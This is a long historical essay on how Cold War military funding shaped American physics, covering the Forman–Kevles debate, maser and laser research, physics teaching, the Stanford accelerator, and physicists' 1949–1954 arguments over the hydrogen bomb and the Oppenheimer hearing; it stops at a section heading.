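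Physicists seem to have used the military here, since they gained a well-funded field while the services never got the weapon they were waiting for. But the episode also supports Forman's claim about topics, because the physicists who joined the programme spent their time making lasers more powerful, whatever they thought of the chances of a weapon.

### Universities and classrooms

The historian Stuart Leslie extended the argument from one field to two universities in *The Cold War and American Science* (1993). According to *Science policy and the Cold War*, an essay on the book, he traced the growth of major laboratories at MIT and Stanford, most of them working on radio, computing, materials, aviation and weapons. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory worked on air defence, and Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory worked on military communications and ways of jamming them. Leslie concluded that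 the military had defined the critical problems for a generation of scientists and engineers, and so determined what they studied, what they built and where they worked. He also thought that MIT's engineering courses had come to follow the needs of national security.

Leslie could show in detail how a contract led to a new building, staff and curriculum, which cannot be seen in national totals. But MIT and Stanford were among the universities with the closest military ties, and much of his evidence concerns engineering, where a customer's needs matter more than in physics. A similar study of a physics department with few defence contracts would be a useful comparison.

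Other historians have found military origins for branches of physics that seem remote from weapons. According to Physics Today, a 2015 article by Benjamin Wilson traced nonlinear optics to the hope, in the early 1960s, of shooting down missiles with lasers. Nicolaas Bloembergen, a founder of the field, was on Culver's list of experts.

Kaiser asked what happened to the teaching of quantum mechanics when the number of students grew so quickly. He compared textbooks, book reviews and lecture notes from before and after the war. His favourite source is a set of notebooks at Caltech in which physics students between 1929 and 1969 wrote down the questions from their oral exams to help later students.

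In the 1930s, examiners wanted calculations, but they also asked what quantum mechanics meant, for example whether it had ended determinism. Students who prepared for such questions in the early 1950s felt cheated. One complained that his work on "paradoxes and queer logical points" had been useless because the examiners only wanted him to solve problems. Another advised memorising the standard problems. Textbooks changed in the same way. By 1962 Herman Feshbach, a leading nuclear physicist at MIT, dismissed the old debate about position and momentum as musty.

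Kaiser's evidence shows that American teachers before the war, including Oppenheimer at Berkeley, treated philosophical questions as part of physics, so a long-standing American indifference to philosophy cannot explain why physics teaching later neglected them. He connects the change to crowded classrooms, and a lecturer with a hundred students can mark calculations more easily than essays. If he is right, small departments should have kept the philosophical questions longer, and the questions should have returned when enrolments collapsed after 1970. Otherwise, the change might reflect a younger generation's impatience with an old debate.

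Kaiser, unlike Forman, attributes the change in physics to the growing number of students. The government paid to train more physicists, and teachers adapted to the larger classes by no longer discussing determinism. Patronage could therefore change which questions physicists thought worth asking without any patron intending it, even among students who never worked on a device with a military use.

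### What the thesis needs in order to hold

The claim that the military redirected physics depends on some idea of where physics would otherwise have gone. American physics of the 1930s is a poor guide because the war changed the subject so much. Physicists' own accounts of what they wanted to study don't settle the matter either, because Forman holds that military patronage had shaped what they wanted. This makes his thesis hard to refute. A physicist who says that the Navy steered him supports it, and Forman can treat one who says that he chose freely as mistaken about his own freedom. The lack of a clear baseline also helps explain how Kevles could see physics diversifying in the same period.

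The essay on Leslie says that research took directions a more traditional university would not have chosen, and later asks whether the money could have gone to ending famine and disease. These two measures of the loss can easily conflict, because a traditional physics department might have ignored both lasers and famine.

Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov provide a comparison with the Soviet Union. Using the archives of the Russian Academy of Sciences, they followed Alexander Prokhorov and Nikolai Basov, who conceived the maser independently at an academic institute in Moscow. The Americans got theirs working first because they had better equipment, but the Russians had a better theory. Gordon had calculated that the maser's spectral line should be 4 kilohertz wide, but the measured width was 6 to 8. Basov included an effect that Gordon had left out and calculated a width of 7 kilohertz.

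The difference gives Forman some support, since the Americans had built the device before they fully understood it. But Soviet physicists also judged research by its practical uses, and the Moscow group's teachers had been combining basic physics with radio technology since the 1930s, before the large postwar increase in military funding. A state that wants useful inventions may encourage gadgeteering whether or not it funds research through the armed forces.

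Both influences also affected the Russians. About a third of the laboratory's research from 1952 was secret. Prokhorov had taken up microwave spectroscopy on the advice of the Academy's president, because the Americans were ahead in it and Soviet physicists were under orders to catch up. If American military money shaped the field, it shaped the Soviet version as well, so the similarity of the two masers can't show what physicists would have done without it.

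A modest version of Forman's thesis survives these difficulties. Wartime equipment and military money made some fields grow much faster than others and rewarded physicists who built devices. The histories of the maser and laser support this well. The stronger claim, that physics left the course it would otherwise have followed, requires an account of that course, which neither Forman nor Leslie has been able to supply.

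Both versions concern research agendas, so a conclusion about how physicists judged the dangers of weapons requires a further step. Perhaps the services paid physicists to study how well weapons worked but neglected their hazards, so physicists knew too little about those hazards. The laser is a poor example, because the Army did pay to make its rangefinders safer for the eyes, though only for its own troops. Or perhaps physicists who misjudged how freely they chose their topics also misjudged how fairly they weighed dangers. This suspicion is reasonable but rests on an analogy, and testing it requires evidence of what physicists said about particular weapons.

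Such evidence can be hard to interpret. Prokhorov became a leading figure in Soviet defence research, yet in 1984 he told an interviewer that war with lasers was a "rather silly thing". Decades of defence work had apparently not made him an enthusiast for every weapon his invention might lead to. But Soviet physicists were then campaigning against President Reagan's plan for missile defence, and Prokhorov's opinion also suited his government.

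## Kevles and other historians against Forman

In 1990 Kevles published a direct challenge to Forman, although the two historians agreed about much of the record. Both wrote that by the late 1940s the government was spending about $1 billion a year on research and development, mostly through the Defense Department and the AEC, and that its spending rose permanently once the Korean War began. Both also counted quantum electronics among the branches of physics with direct ties to national security. But Forman thought military money had turned physicists towards the services' problems, while Kevles thought physics had flourished on it.

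### Did physics have a natural course?

Kevles argued that physics has no natural course from which anyone could have diverted it. Physicists have always worked on what their instruments, ideas and patrons made possible. In an interview with Preposterous Universe, the physicist Sean Carroll's website, Kaiser gives the early example of Galileo, who sold his improved telescope to the Venetian Senate as a military device that would let the city see approaching ships sooner. It would be odd to say Venice's money distorted astronomy. Philanthropic foundations in the 1930s also had their own uses for cyclotrons, so the physics of 1939 isn't a neutral starting point either.

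Forman doesn't need to assume that physics has a natural course if he compares one patron with another. A critic of drug companies can say that they steer medical research towards treatments they can patent, without supposing that medicine would otherwise follow a natural course. Forman could likewise say that physicists would have spent less time on microwave devices if a civilian foundation had received the Navy's research budget in 1946. That claim may be false, but Kevles's point about natural courses doesn't bear on it. Forman did invite the objection, though, because calling something distorted implies that it has a proper shape. The historian Audra Wolfe recalls in *Defending Cold War Science* that he famously wrote of the "distorting" effects of military funding.

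Physicists disagreed about what counts as basic physics. Weisel (2008), in *Properties and Phenomena*, distinguishes two ideas of it. Cosmologists and particle physicists pursue what he calls the Big Questions, about the origin of the universe and the ultimate constituents of matter. Many other physicists think it just as basic to describe how one kind of matter behaves, using laws they already know. Years spent measuring how ammonia absorbs microwaves look like a detour by the first standard but are ordinary physics by the second.

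Weisel's own subject is plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost electrons. The AEC kept its fusion reactor programme secret from 1951 to 1958, partly because a working reactor could have made plutonium for bombs. Its scientists tried to confine plasmas with magnetic fields and discovered many ways a plasma can become unstable. A Princeton group devised a general test of stability, described it at secret meetings in 1955 and published it in 1958. Although the programme had a practical aim, Weisel calls the test perhaps the most important early accomplishment of the Princeton theorists.

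Weisel partly supports the historian Roger Geiger, who thought that the interests of patrons and scientists "largely coincided" in the earlier postwar years. Forman could agree, since he believed that patronage had brought their interests together. Choosing between these views requires knowing what the scientists wanted before the money arrived. In fusion, at least, the patron sometimes wanted to go faster than the scientists did. Lyman Spitzer, who led the Princeton project, remembered being surprised and a little worried when Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, took scientists aside to ask how much money they could use.

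### Did physics become more varied?

Kevles also claimed that military support had made physics more diverse. Particle physics, which had no evident military use, prospered alongside quantum electronics and microelectronics. Individual physicists could also combine military and fundamental research. Marlan Scully, a quantum optics theorist, worked on military devices while studying the foundations of quantum mechanics, and each line of research helped the other.

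These examples don't establish that the field as a whole became more varied. With 20 to 25 times as much money, nearly every branch could grow, including branches whose share was shrinking. In McMillen's count for 1952–53, nuclear physics took 64 per cent of the federal money for university departments, which suggests little variety, though the category evidently included the big accelerators. The figure also can't show a trend without a prewar equivalent. Historians could measure the trend by sorting the papers in *Physics Abstracts* by subject for, say, 1938 and 1953.

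Physics could have diversified and still leaned towards military needs. Kevles himself concluded that it had both diversified and joined the research network of national security "across a broad front". Forman could accept this conclusion and reply that his objection was to physics joining that network.

The two historians also interpret physicists' contentment differently. According to Zuoyue Wang's *The politics of big science in the Cold War*, Kevles thought most physicists welcomed these changes and were not at all unhappy to contribute to national security, especially after the Korean War began. Forman would answer that people often come to like the work that is open to them. Physicists' contentment is consistent with both accounts, but its timing might help decide between them. If physicists without defence contracts became more willing to do weapons work in the summer of 1950 as quickly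 as those who had them, the war would be the more likely cause. If physicists' opinions changed when their contracts began, patronage would be the more likely cause.

This test also matters for risk judgment. Wolfe notes that some diplomatic historians now think American and Soviet leaders believed what they said about communism and capitalism. Many physicists may have believed it too. If so, a physicist with a Navy contract might have thought new weapons were necessary because North Korea had invaded the South, and would have thought so even without the contract.

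### Physicists who advised their own patrons

Physicists also sat on the committees that told the government what to fund. Wang used archives to trace one of the most expensive cases, a two-mile electron accelerator at Stanford University. Electrons radiate away much of their energy when they travel in circles, so Stanford's physicists wanted to accelerate them in a straight line. In April 1957 they asked the Defense Department, the AEC and NSF for $78 million. Their proposal contained little justification beyond the machine's value to particle physics.

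The Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October, and Eisenhower brought a group of scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. The committee and the AEC's advisers set up a panel on particle physics under Piore, who was by then at IBM. Piore thought the AEC did a poor job of supporting research, and he encouraged ONR to offer to be the sole sponsor of the Stanford machine. Wolfgang Panofsky, one of the leaders of the Stanford project, was a consultant to the committee.

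Senior Pentagon officials were lukewarm about the accelerator because they saw no direct military use for it, and the project's supporters tried to supply one. A paper apparently written by the committee's staff noted that people had suggested linear accelerators as weapons against bombs and missiles. It admitted that nothing had come of these ideas but argued that the technology was relevant to the Defense Department. The Stanford physicists, by contrast, gave Piore's panel technical reasons and didn't mention the Cold War. This is good evidence for Kevles, because scientists and their allies used military arguments to seek something that the Pentagon's leaders hadn't asked for.

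Eisenhower approved the project in April 1959, and the Budget Bureau then arranged for the AEC to sponsor it. Congress authorised it in September 1961 at an estimated $114 million, more than six times McMillen's total for all university physics departments in 1952–53. Wang concluded that his limited evidence seemed to support Kevles's idea of "mutual dependence". He added that after Sputnik physicists felt less dependent on the military than they had in the years Forman and Kevles studied.

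Forman could answer that the advisers owed their influence to defence work. Wang himself says that Eisenhower and Kennedy backed the accelerator partly to reward their science advisers for help with the arms race and arms control. If physicists were using the government, only some of them were, since particle physicists were prominent among government advisers and the money went to their field over the objections of other physicists. Isidor Rabi, a member of the committee, thought the machine far exceeded the needs of physics. Eugene Wigner worried about its effect on other sciences and on defence research. Stanley Livingston, who directed another electron accelerator, called it "premature, unwise, and probably useless".

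Stanford wanted an accelerator that could eventually reach 45 billion electron volts. Hans Bethe objected that nobody knew of interesting things to study above 7 billion. The Stanford physicists conceded that they had no specific justification for the higher figure yet, but they listed problems that might require it and argued that physicists had often used instruments in ways nobody expected. This preference for building the instrument first fits Forman's account of gadgeteering. At Stanford, however, it led to strong evidence for quarks and the discovery of the tau lepton, a heavy relative of the electron.

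Strauss and his successor at the AEC, John McCone, distrusted the accelerator project because it came from scientists whose views on defence they disliked. Strauss particularly resented the committee's support for a ban on nuclear tests. The project survived their opposition, so physicists with allies in the White House could oppose the AEC on testing and still get its money, but junior physicists on AEC contracts had no such protection.

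### Nonlinear optics and the consultants

Benjamin Wilson's 2015 article on nonlinear optics, *The Consultants*, poses a different problem for Forman. The field's name refers to the way a material responds to light. In weak light, the electric charges inside a material shift in proportion to the light's electric field. In a laser beam, the field is strong enough for further terms to matter:

P = ε₀(χ₁E + χ₂E² + …)

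Here E is the light's electric field, P measures how far the charges shift, ε₀ is a constant and the χ's describe the material. If the field oscillates as cos ωt, its square contains a part that oscillates as cos 2ωt, so the material emits some light at twice the original frequency. Physicists at the University of Michigan observed this in 1961, when they sent red laser light through a quartz crystal and a little ultraviolet light came out.

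Shooting down a missile with a laser required an understanding of what intense light does to matter. A beam strong enough to damage the target may also disturb the air it passes through, and so spread out or lose energy. AIP's *Light and Shadow* (2018), the abstract of a lecture on Wilson's research, describes how consultants to the Institute for Defense Analyses, including Bloembergen and Townes, began to study laser missile defence in the early 1960s. Their work on intense light launched a new field, and Bloembergen later won a Nobel Prize for his work in it.

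Wilson argues that "patronage" is too simple a word for this. A patron normally pays a client to serve the patron's own purpose, but these consultants helped the military decide what it could want from lasers, then pursued the unclassified part of the same physics at their universities. In Wilson's account, a small circle of experts who moved between secret and public research created the field, and neither government contracts nor the laser itself can explain it.

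Forman could treat this as a stronger version of his thesis. He had argued that physicists came to want what the services wanted, and in this case the two are hard to tell apart. Wilson's evidence also gives Kevles little support, since it ties a new branch of open physics to a weapons problem. But it weakens Forman's question about who was using whom, which assumes two parties with separate aims. It also exposes a gap in Forman's method, since a historian who looked only at contracts could tell which agency paid for Bloembergen's laboratory and still miss the consulting that led him to the problem.

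The same gap affects research on risk judgment. If Wilson is right, a scientist's grants may reveal less about how he judged risk than his consulting, his clearance and the people he met through both. Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025) describes a 2025 book in which Wilson extended his criticism to arms-control advisers.

We can't tell from one field how common such circles were. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, Wilson has planned a second book on other fields that national security concerns created or changed, including atomic spectroscopy. It would also help to know how many early papers on nonlinear optics came from people outside the consultants' circle. If most of them did, the laser itself would explain more of the field's growth than Wilson allows.

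### Moral verdicts and foreign comparisons

Wolfe watched historians at a conference argue over the phrase "Cold War Social Science" and concluded that they were arguing about blame. Some of the scholars the phrase seemed to implicate were colleagues or mentors of people in the room. She partly agrees with Forman's side, and calls the effects of military funding "pervasive and pernicious". But she thinks that historians who carefully trace ties to the defence industry risk excusing everyone else. American officials also used open, civilian science to advertise their country's freedom, and put the AEC under civilian control partly for that reason.

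Wolfe's criticism of "following the money" is persuasive but limited. A list of contracts can't explain why officials thought that research with no military use would help to win the Cold War, but the money still needs to be counted carefully. Wolfe repeats an estimate that ONR alone supplied more than three-quarters of federal investment in scientific research in the late 1940s and early 1950s. McMillen's figure for university physics in 1952–53 was 27 per cent.

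Isaac (2007), in *The Human Sciences in Cold War America*, similarly criticizes "moralistic, and sometimes tendentious" histories of the social sciences and related fields. He wants historians to connect postwar research with trends from the 1920s and 1930s and attribute less of it to the Cold War. This advice also suits physics, where teams were building large machines before the war. But Forman's main claim, which is about what physicists worked on and why, could be true even if nobody deserved blame.

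In *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, Heyck and Kaiser (2010) say that the first historians of Cold War science often told its story as a modern version of Faust. They cite Forman and Kevles among the early studies. Later historians found that relations between scientists and the state varied by country, agency and person. Heyck and Kaiser conclude that the source and scale of the money did not determine the results. For example, one military-funded project that interviewed Soviet refugees concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe.

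This example is consistent with Forman's thesis, because he claimed that patrons influenced which questions researchers studied, and the military had good reason to ask about Soviet stability. It is more relevant to risk judgment, because these researchers took military money and still reported something unwelcome about the enemy. However, they were social scientists, and they were not assessing the dangers of their patron's own weapons.

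Comparisons with other countries have given Forman some support. Oreskes and Krige (2014), in *Science and Technology in the Global Cold War*, argue that government and military patronage imposed project-based methods, teamwork and security restrictions on research, even in fields far from weapons, such as agriculture and medicine. But a fair comparison would have to examine the experiments and calculations themselves, because official descriptions of research are poor evidence. Soviet leaders valued science for its practical results, and Wolfe says that successful Soviet scientists learned to describe basic research in those terms, while American officials in the 1950s encouraged professors to call their work pure.

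### Facts, counterfactuals and values

Some of this dispute is factual. Historians can find out whether the mix of topics changed, whether officers or professors suggested new projects, and how many founders of a field were defence consultants. The best sources would be agency correspondence, rejected proposals, and papers sorted by both subject and funder. If professors usually proposed the topics and officers approved nearly all of them, Kevles would be right about who took the initiative. Forman would have direct evidence for a claim that now rests on inferences about what physicists had come to want if the records showed that officers turned down good proposals for lack of military interest.

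Archives cannot directly show what physicists would have done with another patron. The question is easier to assess if the alternative was a real possibility. NSF is the obvious choice, because Bush proposed it in 1945 and its delay left ONR to fund physics. Politics could have gone differently too. According to Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, Jessica Wang at least implied this in her history of scientists and anticommunism, since scientists' organisations were influential enough just after the war to help win civilian control of atomic energy.

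According to a research note from CHSTM, a history-of-science consortium, the University of Chicago funded its Basic Research Institutes almost entirely with industrial money for their first fifteen years. The institutes grew out of Chicago's work for the Manhattan Project, so their physicists had been through the same war as colleagues who later took Navy contracts. Comparing the two groups would help separate the effects of postwar patronage from those of the war, which Galison thinks reached every aspect of postwar history. If both groups chose much the same topics, that would count against Forman's thesis. Historians would first have to check the accounts, since companies and the Navy could have paid for different parts of the same laboratory.

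Historians can also follow one field while its funding changes. Funding for the fusion programme was sluggish in the 1960s and grew rapidly in the 1970s. Weisel found that plasma physicists' idea of basic research narrowed in the 1970s, under pressure from the fusion effort and the AEC's management. The programme aimed to produce electricity, so such pressure doesn't require a military purpose. In oceanography, Navy funding fell steeply at the end of the Cold War. According to *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history by Naomi Oreskes, oceanographers moved towards environmental questions. That supports Forman's view that topics follow money, although public concern about the environment was growing anyway.

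Particle physics is a harder test for Kevles. His *The Changed Partnership* describes how physicists in the early 1980s asked the Reagan administration for the Superconducting Super Collider, an accelerator in a circular tunnel about 52 miles around. Congress cancelled it in 1993, two years after the Soviet Union collapsed. Cost and worries about economic competitiveness also counted against it, but the timing suggests that even the branch of physics furthest from weapons had depended on the Cold War.

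Whether any of this was a loss depends on what one values in physics. The physicist Robert Wilson, the first director of the accelerator laboratory Fermilab, told Congress that particle physics did nothing directly for the country's defence except to help make it "worth defending". Zuoyue Wang called this argument moving but vague, and wrote that the push for higher energies had increasingly become special pleading for "socially useless activities". On that view, the military's interest in lasers may have benefited physics. Someone who cares most about the Big Questions could instead regret the years that good physicists spent on radar.

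## Physicists' advice on the hydrogen bomb, and what it cost them

In August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb. Lewis Strauss, one of the AEC's five commissioners, wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which would get its energy from fusing light nuclei. He proposed an effort as large as the wartime Manhattan Project. The AEC asked its General Advisory Committee for an opinion.

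Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington at the end of October, and all eight advised against a crash programme. Oppenheimer chaired the meeting. The others were Conant, DuBridge, Rabi, the physicist Enrico Fermi, the metallurgist Cyril Smith, Oliver Buckley of Bell Laboratories and Hartley Rowe, an executive of the United Fruit Company. Several had led wartime weapons work, and the academics came from institutions that relied heavily on defence money.

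The committee's opposition to the bomb is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that dependent scientists tell their patron what it wants to hear, because the patron was divided. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to President Truman, shows that three of the five commissioners, including the chairman, David Lilienthal, also opposed the bomb. The committee was disagreeing more with the Joint Chiefs of Staff and some powerful members of Congress than with the agency it advised.

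### The committee's reasons

The proposed bomb, which physicists called the Super, would use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. It would almost certainly also need some tritium, a rarer form that had to be made in reactors. The General Advisory Committee (1949) warned that only exploding a complete bomb could show whether a design worked, but it put the chance of success within five years at better than even. Technical doubts were a reason not to rush, but they can't explain why six of the committee's eight members wanted the United States to give up the weapon altogether.

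The strategic argument was that atomic bombs were already sufficient. DuBridge made this argument in a letter that December, which Galison and Bernstein found in government records (*In Any Light*, 1989). The area a bomb destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only 100 times the area. DuBridge thought 30 atomic bombs would be enough for any realistic target. Each Super would use the fissile material of four atomic bombs, plus tritium that took up enough reactor time to make four more. It would therefore replace 30 bombs while using the resources of eight. After allowing for the extra time and effort, he estimated that the Super was only two or three times as efficient for the area destroyed. If delivered by ship, it would also benefit the Soviet Union more, because the United States had more large ports that could be attacked.

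The moral argument against the Super concerned its destructive power. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and "should never be produced". Fermi and Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that all nations pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could detect another country's test, but they left open what to do if the Soviet Union refused the pledge.

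Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, saw no moral difference between one Super and the 143 atomic bombs that would burn the same 1,000 square miles. DuBridge answered this kind of objection by saying that if the country's moral position was already bad, that was no reason to make it worse. The advisory committee also feared the radioactivity from a few Supers, and the AEC accepted in its memorandum that perhaps ten of them might dangerously pollute the atmosphere.

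In the same report, the committee asked for more fissile material, more atomic weapons for the battlefield and a new source of neutrons, and told the AEC not to dismiss projects because they were expensive. So its members still supported their patron's weapons work in general, and an agency with many weapons projects can tolerate advisers who reject one of them. Still, they could have recommended a different set of weapons without using the word "genocide", so their objection seems to have been moral as well.

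Some of the bomb's supporters had a more obvious stake in the decision. Ernest Lawrence directed the AEC-funded Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, which hoped to build a reactor to supply the neutrons for making tritium. He and his colleague Luis Alvarez told McMahon that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. It was actually behind, and exploded its first true hydrogen bomb three years after the United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952. Scientists seeking support for a project might be expected to make this error, but Strauss, who had no laboratory to fund, feared the same thing. Robert Serber, the leading theorist at Berkeley, also wanted the reactor, but he thought the Super would never work and sided with Oppenheimer.

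### Why they kept changing their minds

Galison and Bernstein wrote partly to correct the impression that two fixed camps fought over the hydrogen bomb, which they blame on the transcript of Oppenheimer's 1954 hearing. Fermi recommended work on the bomb in 1944, opposed it after Hiroshima, urged it again in 1947, condemned it in October 1949 and helped with it after Truman's decision to develop it. Lawrence joined Fermi, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton in opposing it in September 1945, when the four said they would rather lose a war than win one with such a weapon.

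Money explains these reversals poorly, because government support for physics grew throughout while opinions moved back and forth. The reversals follow political events much more closely: the bombing of Japan, the failure of negotiations on international control at the end of 1946, and the Soviet test. But Lawrence and Oppenheimer responded to the Soviet test in opposite ways, so fear of the Soviet Union doesn't fully explain the reversals either. They also disagreed about whether American restraint could stop an arms race.

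Persuasion by respected colleagues seems the most likely cause of the fastest changes of opinion. On 21 October 1949 Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", and nine days later he signed the majority's statement against it. He later attributed the change partly to Conant's firm opposition. On the Saturday of the meeting Fermi and Rabi spoke in favour of going ahead, and on the Sunday they signed their condemnation of the weapon. There was no new money between the two days, and no recorded new calculation or Soviet action.

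### Twelve physicists and an order to keep quiet

Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, and ordered the AEC to release nothing more about it without his approval. Lilienthal told the advisory committee, and wrote in his diary that the meeting was "like a funeral party". Galison and Bernstein doubt that the physicists' arguments on either side decided the matter, since Truman and his Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, already leaned towards the bomb.

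A few days later, at the end of an American Physical Society meeting in New York, twelve prominent physicists issued a protest, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed on the same page as Oppenheimer's *Fateful Decision* (1950). The physicists called the bomb "a means of extermination of whole populations" and said that no nation had the right to use it, however righteous its cause. They asked the government to promise never to use the bomb first, but did not ask Truman to reverse his decision, and they accepted that preventing the bomb's use could justify developing it. They also predicted that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb in less than the four years it had taken to match the atomic bomb, which proved about right.

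Eleven of the twelve signers worked at universities, and they openly criticised a weapon the president had just approved even though physics departments depended on defence money. But the signers, who included two laboratory or institute directors, a dean and the chairman of a physics department, were not typical of the people who depended on that money. A graduate student on a Navy contract would have taken a different risk by signing.

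The secrecy order had a more direct effect than money. The AEC barred its employees and consultants from discussing even unclassified technical points about the bomb. When Hans Bethe of Cornell, one of the twelve, wrote about it for *Scientific American*, the AEC demanded cuts. According to *Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, the magazine stopped the presses and burned 3,000 copies, though its editors thought none of the deleted material was secret.

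Oppenheimer said less in public during these weeks than he did in private. On national television he complained that officials had taken the decision "on the basis of facts held secret", but he did not say that he had advised against the bomb. Two days later Bethe told the physicist Victor Weisskopf that Oppenheimer agreed with the protests and wanted to keep the issue alive. Oppenheimer was censoring himself, but a presidential order is enough to explain this without supposing that he feared for his income.

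Pressure to keep quiet also came from other scientists. Harold Urey, a chemist at Chicago, had publicly called for the bomb in January. By April he was avoiding the subject because, he told an associate, he did not want to be "labeled the father of the hydrogen bomb".

### Bethe's refusal and return

Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. In October 1949 Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's most persistent advocate, came to Cornell to recruit him, and Bethe seriously considered going. Then he talked with Weisskopf and another physicist, George Placzek, about what a war with hydrogen bombs would be like. They agreed that even the winners would not have a world they wanted to preserve, and Bethe decided not to join the project.

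In February 1950 Bethe told Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, that developing the bomb was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security", and that he would not discuss it. He added that a war might change his mind. In June, North Korea invaded the South, and later that year China entered the fighting. Bethe agreed to act as a consultant, still hoping the bomb would turn out to be impossible.

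Bethe had named his condition for returning four months before the war began, which makes fear of the Soviet Union a more convincing explanation than if he had offered it only afterwards. Money explains very little, since Los Alamos had wanted him all along. Evidence of Soviet spying did not bring him back either. The case of Klaus Fuchs, who had passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, did not change the position of Bethe, Oppenheimer or Conant, although Strauss had planned to show Bethe parts of Fuchs's confession and had predicted that it would "straighten Bethe out".

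Other physicists continued to refuse to work on the hydrogen bomb. The geologist Kirtley Mather (1950) said in February that the AEC was having great difficulty finding scientists for the project, because some who had worked on the atomic bomb out of fear of Germany did not feel the same about Russia. In March 1951, with the Korean War well under way, John Wheeler invited his former student Richard Feynman to join a hydrogen bomb group at Princeton. Wheeler put the chance of a wider war by September at 40 per cent or more, but Feynman declined.

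### The new design

By then the Super's feasibility was in doubt. Calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that the fusion reaction would die out before burning much of the deuterium. The estimated need for tritium had also risen so far that Gordon Dean, the AEC's new chairman, warned Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean forgoing 100 or 150 atomic bombs.

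In early 1951 Ulam and Teller realized that radiation from an exploding atomic bomb could compress the hydrogen fuel to a high density, whereas earlier designs had tried mainly to heat it. The hydrogen bomb now looked feasible and comparatively cheap. Bethe joined the work in earnest, and Fermi and Rabi also contributed.

The new design did not answer the moral objection, because the bomb would kill as many people as before. But it did make a Soviet bomb seem more likely, since if American physicists could build one, Soviet physicists probably could too. Bethe had said in February 1950 that the only reason to develop the bomb was that the Russians might get it first, so it is hard to separate the technical news from fear of the Soviet Union in his case. He does not seem to have welcomed the discovery. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) quotes a 1996 oral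 history in which he said he would have been happy if "we had remained ignorant".

Oppenheimer gave a less flattering reason for the change of mood. When a design is "technically sweet", he said in 1954, "you go ahead and do it" and argue about its use afterwards. Weisskopf similarly recalled that his misgivings at wartime Los Alamos faded as he became absorbed in the daily work. Both accounts describe something closer to a change in risk judgment than to self-censorship, and neither man attributed it to pay. But the attraction of the work had limits. Weisskopf refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, and in 1952 Oppenheimer joined a State Department panel that tried to stop the first full test.

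Strauss suspected that the bomb's opponents let their morals influence their physics, and complained in 1951 that people who had once given moral reasons for opposing the Super were now giving technical ones. Some evidence supports him. Ulam thought Oppenheimer seemed "rather glad" to hear of the difficulties, and a panel under Oppenheimer judged a hydrogen bomb unlikely within five years, less than two years before the first test. However, the panel relied on calculations that were correct for the old design. Its members included Alvarez and three generals who usually favoured the bomb, although Alvarez later claimed that Oppenheimer had duped him. Teller had been forecasting success since 1944 without a working design. Both sides tended to predict what they hoped for, whether or not they stood to gain financially.

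### Removing the advisers

Supporters of the bomb tried to reduce its opponents' influence in government. In May 1950 William Borden, McMahon's chief aide, proposed filling vacancies at the AEC with people who wanted the weapon. In the spring of 1952 Urey and three other chemists, among them Wendell Latimer and Kenneth Pitzer of Berkeley, wrote to Truman to oppose Oppenheimer's reappointment to the advisory committee. Teller told the FBI that he hoped Oppenheimer would lose all his military responsibilities. That summer the terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge ran out, and Truman did not reappoint them.

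This was selection, but it was incomplete. Rabi, who had signed the statement calling the bomb evil, succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman.

### The hearing of 1954

Strauss became chairman of the AEC in July 1953. When the Soviet Union announced a hydrogen bomb test the next month, he concluded that Oppenheimer had been dangerously wrong, and soon sent for Oppenheimer's security files. In November Borden accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, partly because Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

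Many of the AEC's charges, which followed in December, concerned Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives. But the AEC also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb on moral and technical grounds, continuing to oppose it after Truman's decision, and persuading other scientists not to work on it. Pitzer had made the last accusation to the FBI in 1952.

At the hearing, the lawyer Roger Robb questioned Oppenheimer about the wording of secret advice he had signed more than four years earlier. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints part of the exchange. Oppenheimer said the committee had told the AEC that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. Robb reminded him that the majority had written "never be produced", and Oppenheimer conceded that they had opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort.

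Teller testified that the United States could have had the bomb about four years earlier if Oppenheimer had given it moral support in 1945. Bethe disagreed. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he told the board that there had been no clear technical programme to follow in January 1950, so nobody could have delayed it.

The AEC withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance that June by a vote of four to one, with the physicist Henry Smyth dissenting. The majority based its decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations, and said it attached no importance to his opinions in the 1949 debate. That can't have reassured other advisers much, since they had seen a government lawyer cross-examine him on those opinions.

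The witnesses divided largely according to their earlier views on the hydrogen bomb. All eight who testified against Oppenheimer had supported it in 1949, but so had five who testified for him, including Bradbury and the mathematician John von Neumann.

Of the eight men who signed the 1949 advice, only Oppenheimer lost his clearance, so dissent alone was evidently not enough. He also had a left-wing past, which made his opponents' case much stronger, and he had angered the Air Force by arguing for less reliance on strategic nuclear bombing. The government had known about much of his past when it cleared him before, so his opponents might never have brought a case without his advice on the bomb.

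### Investigations of other physicists

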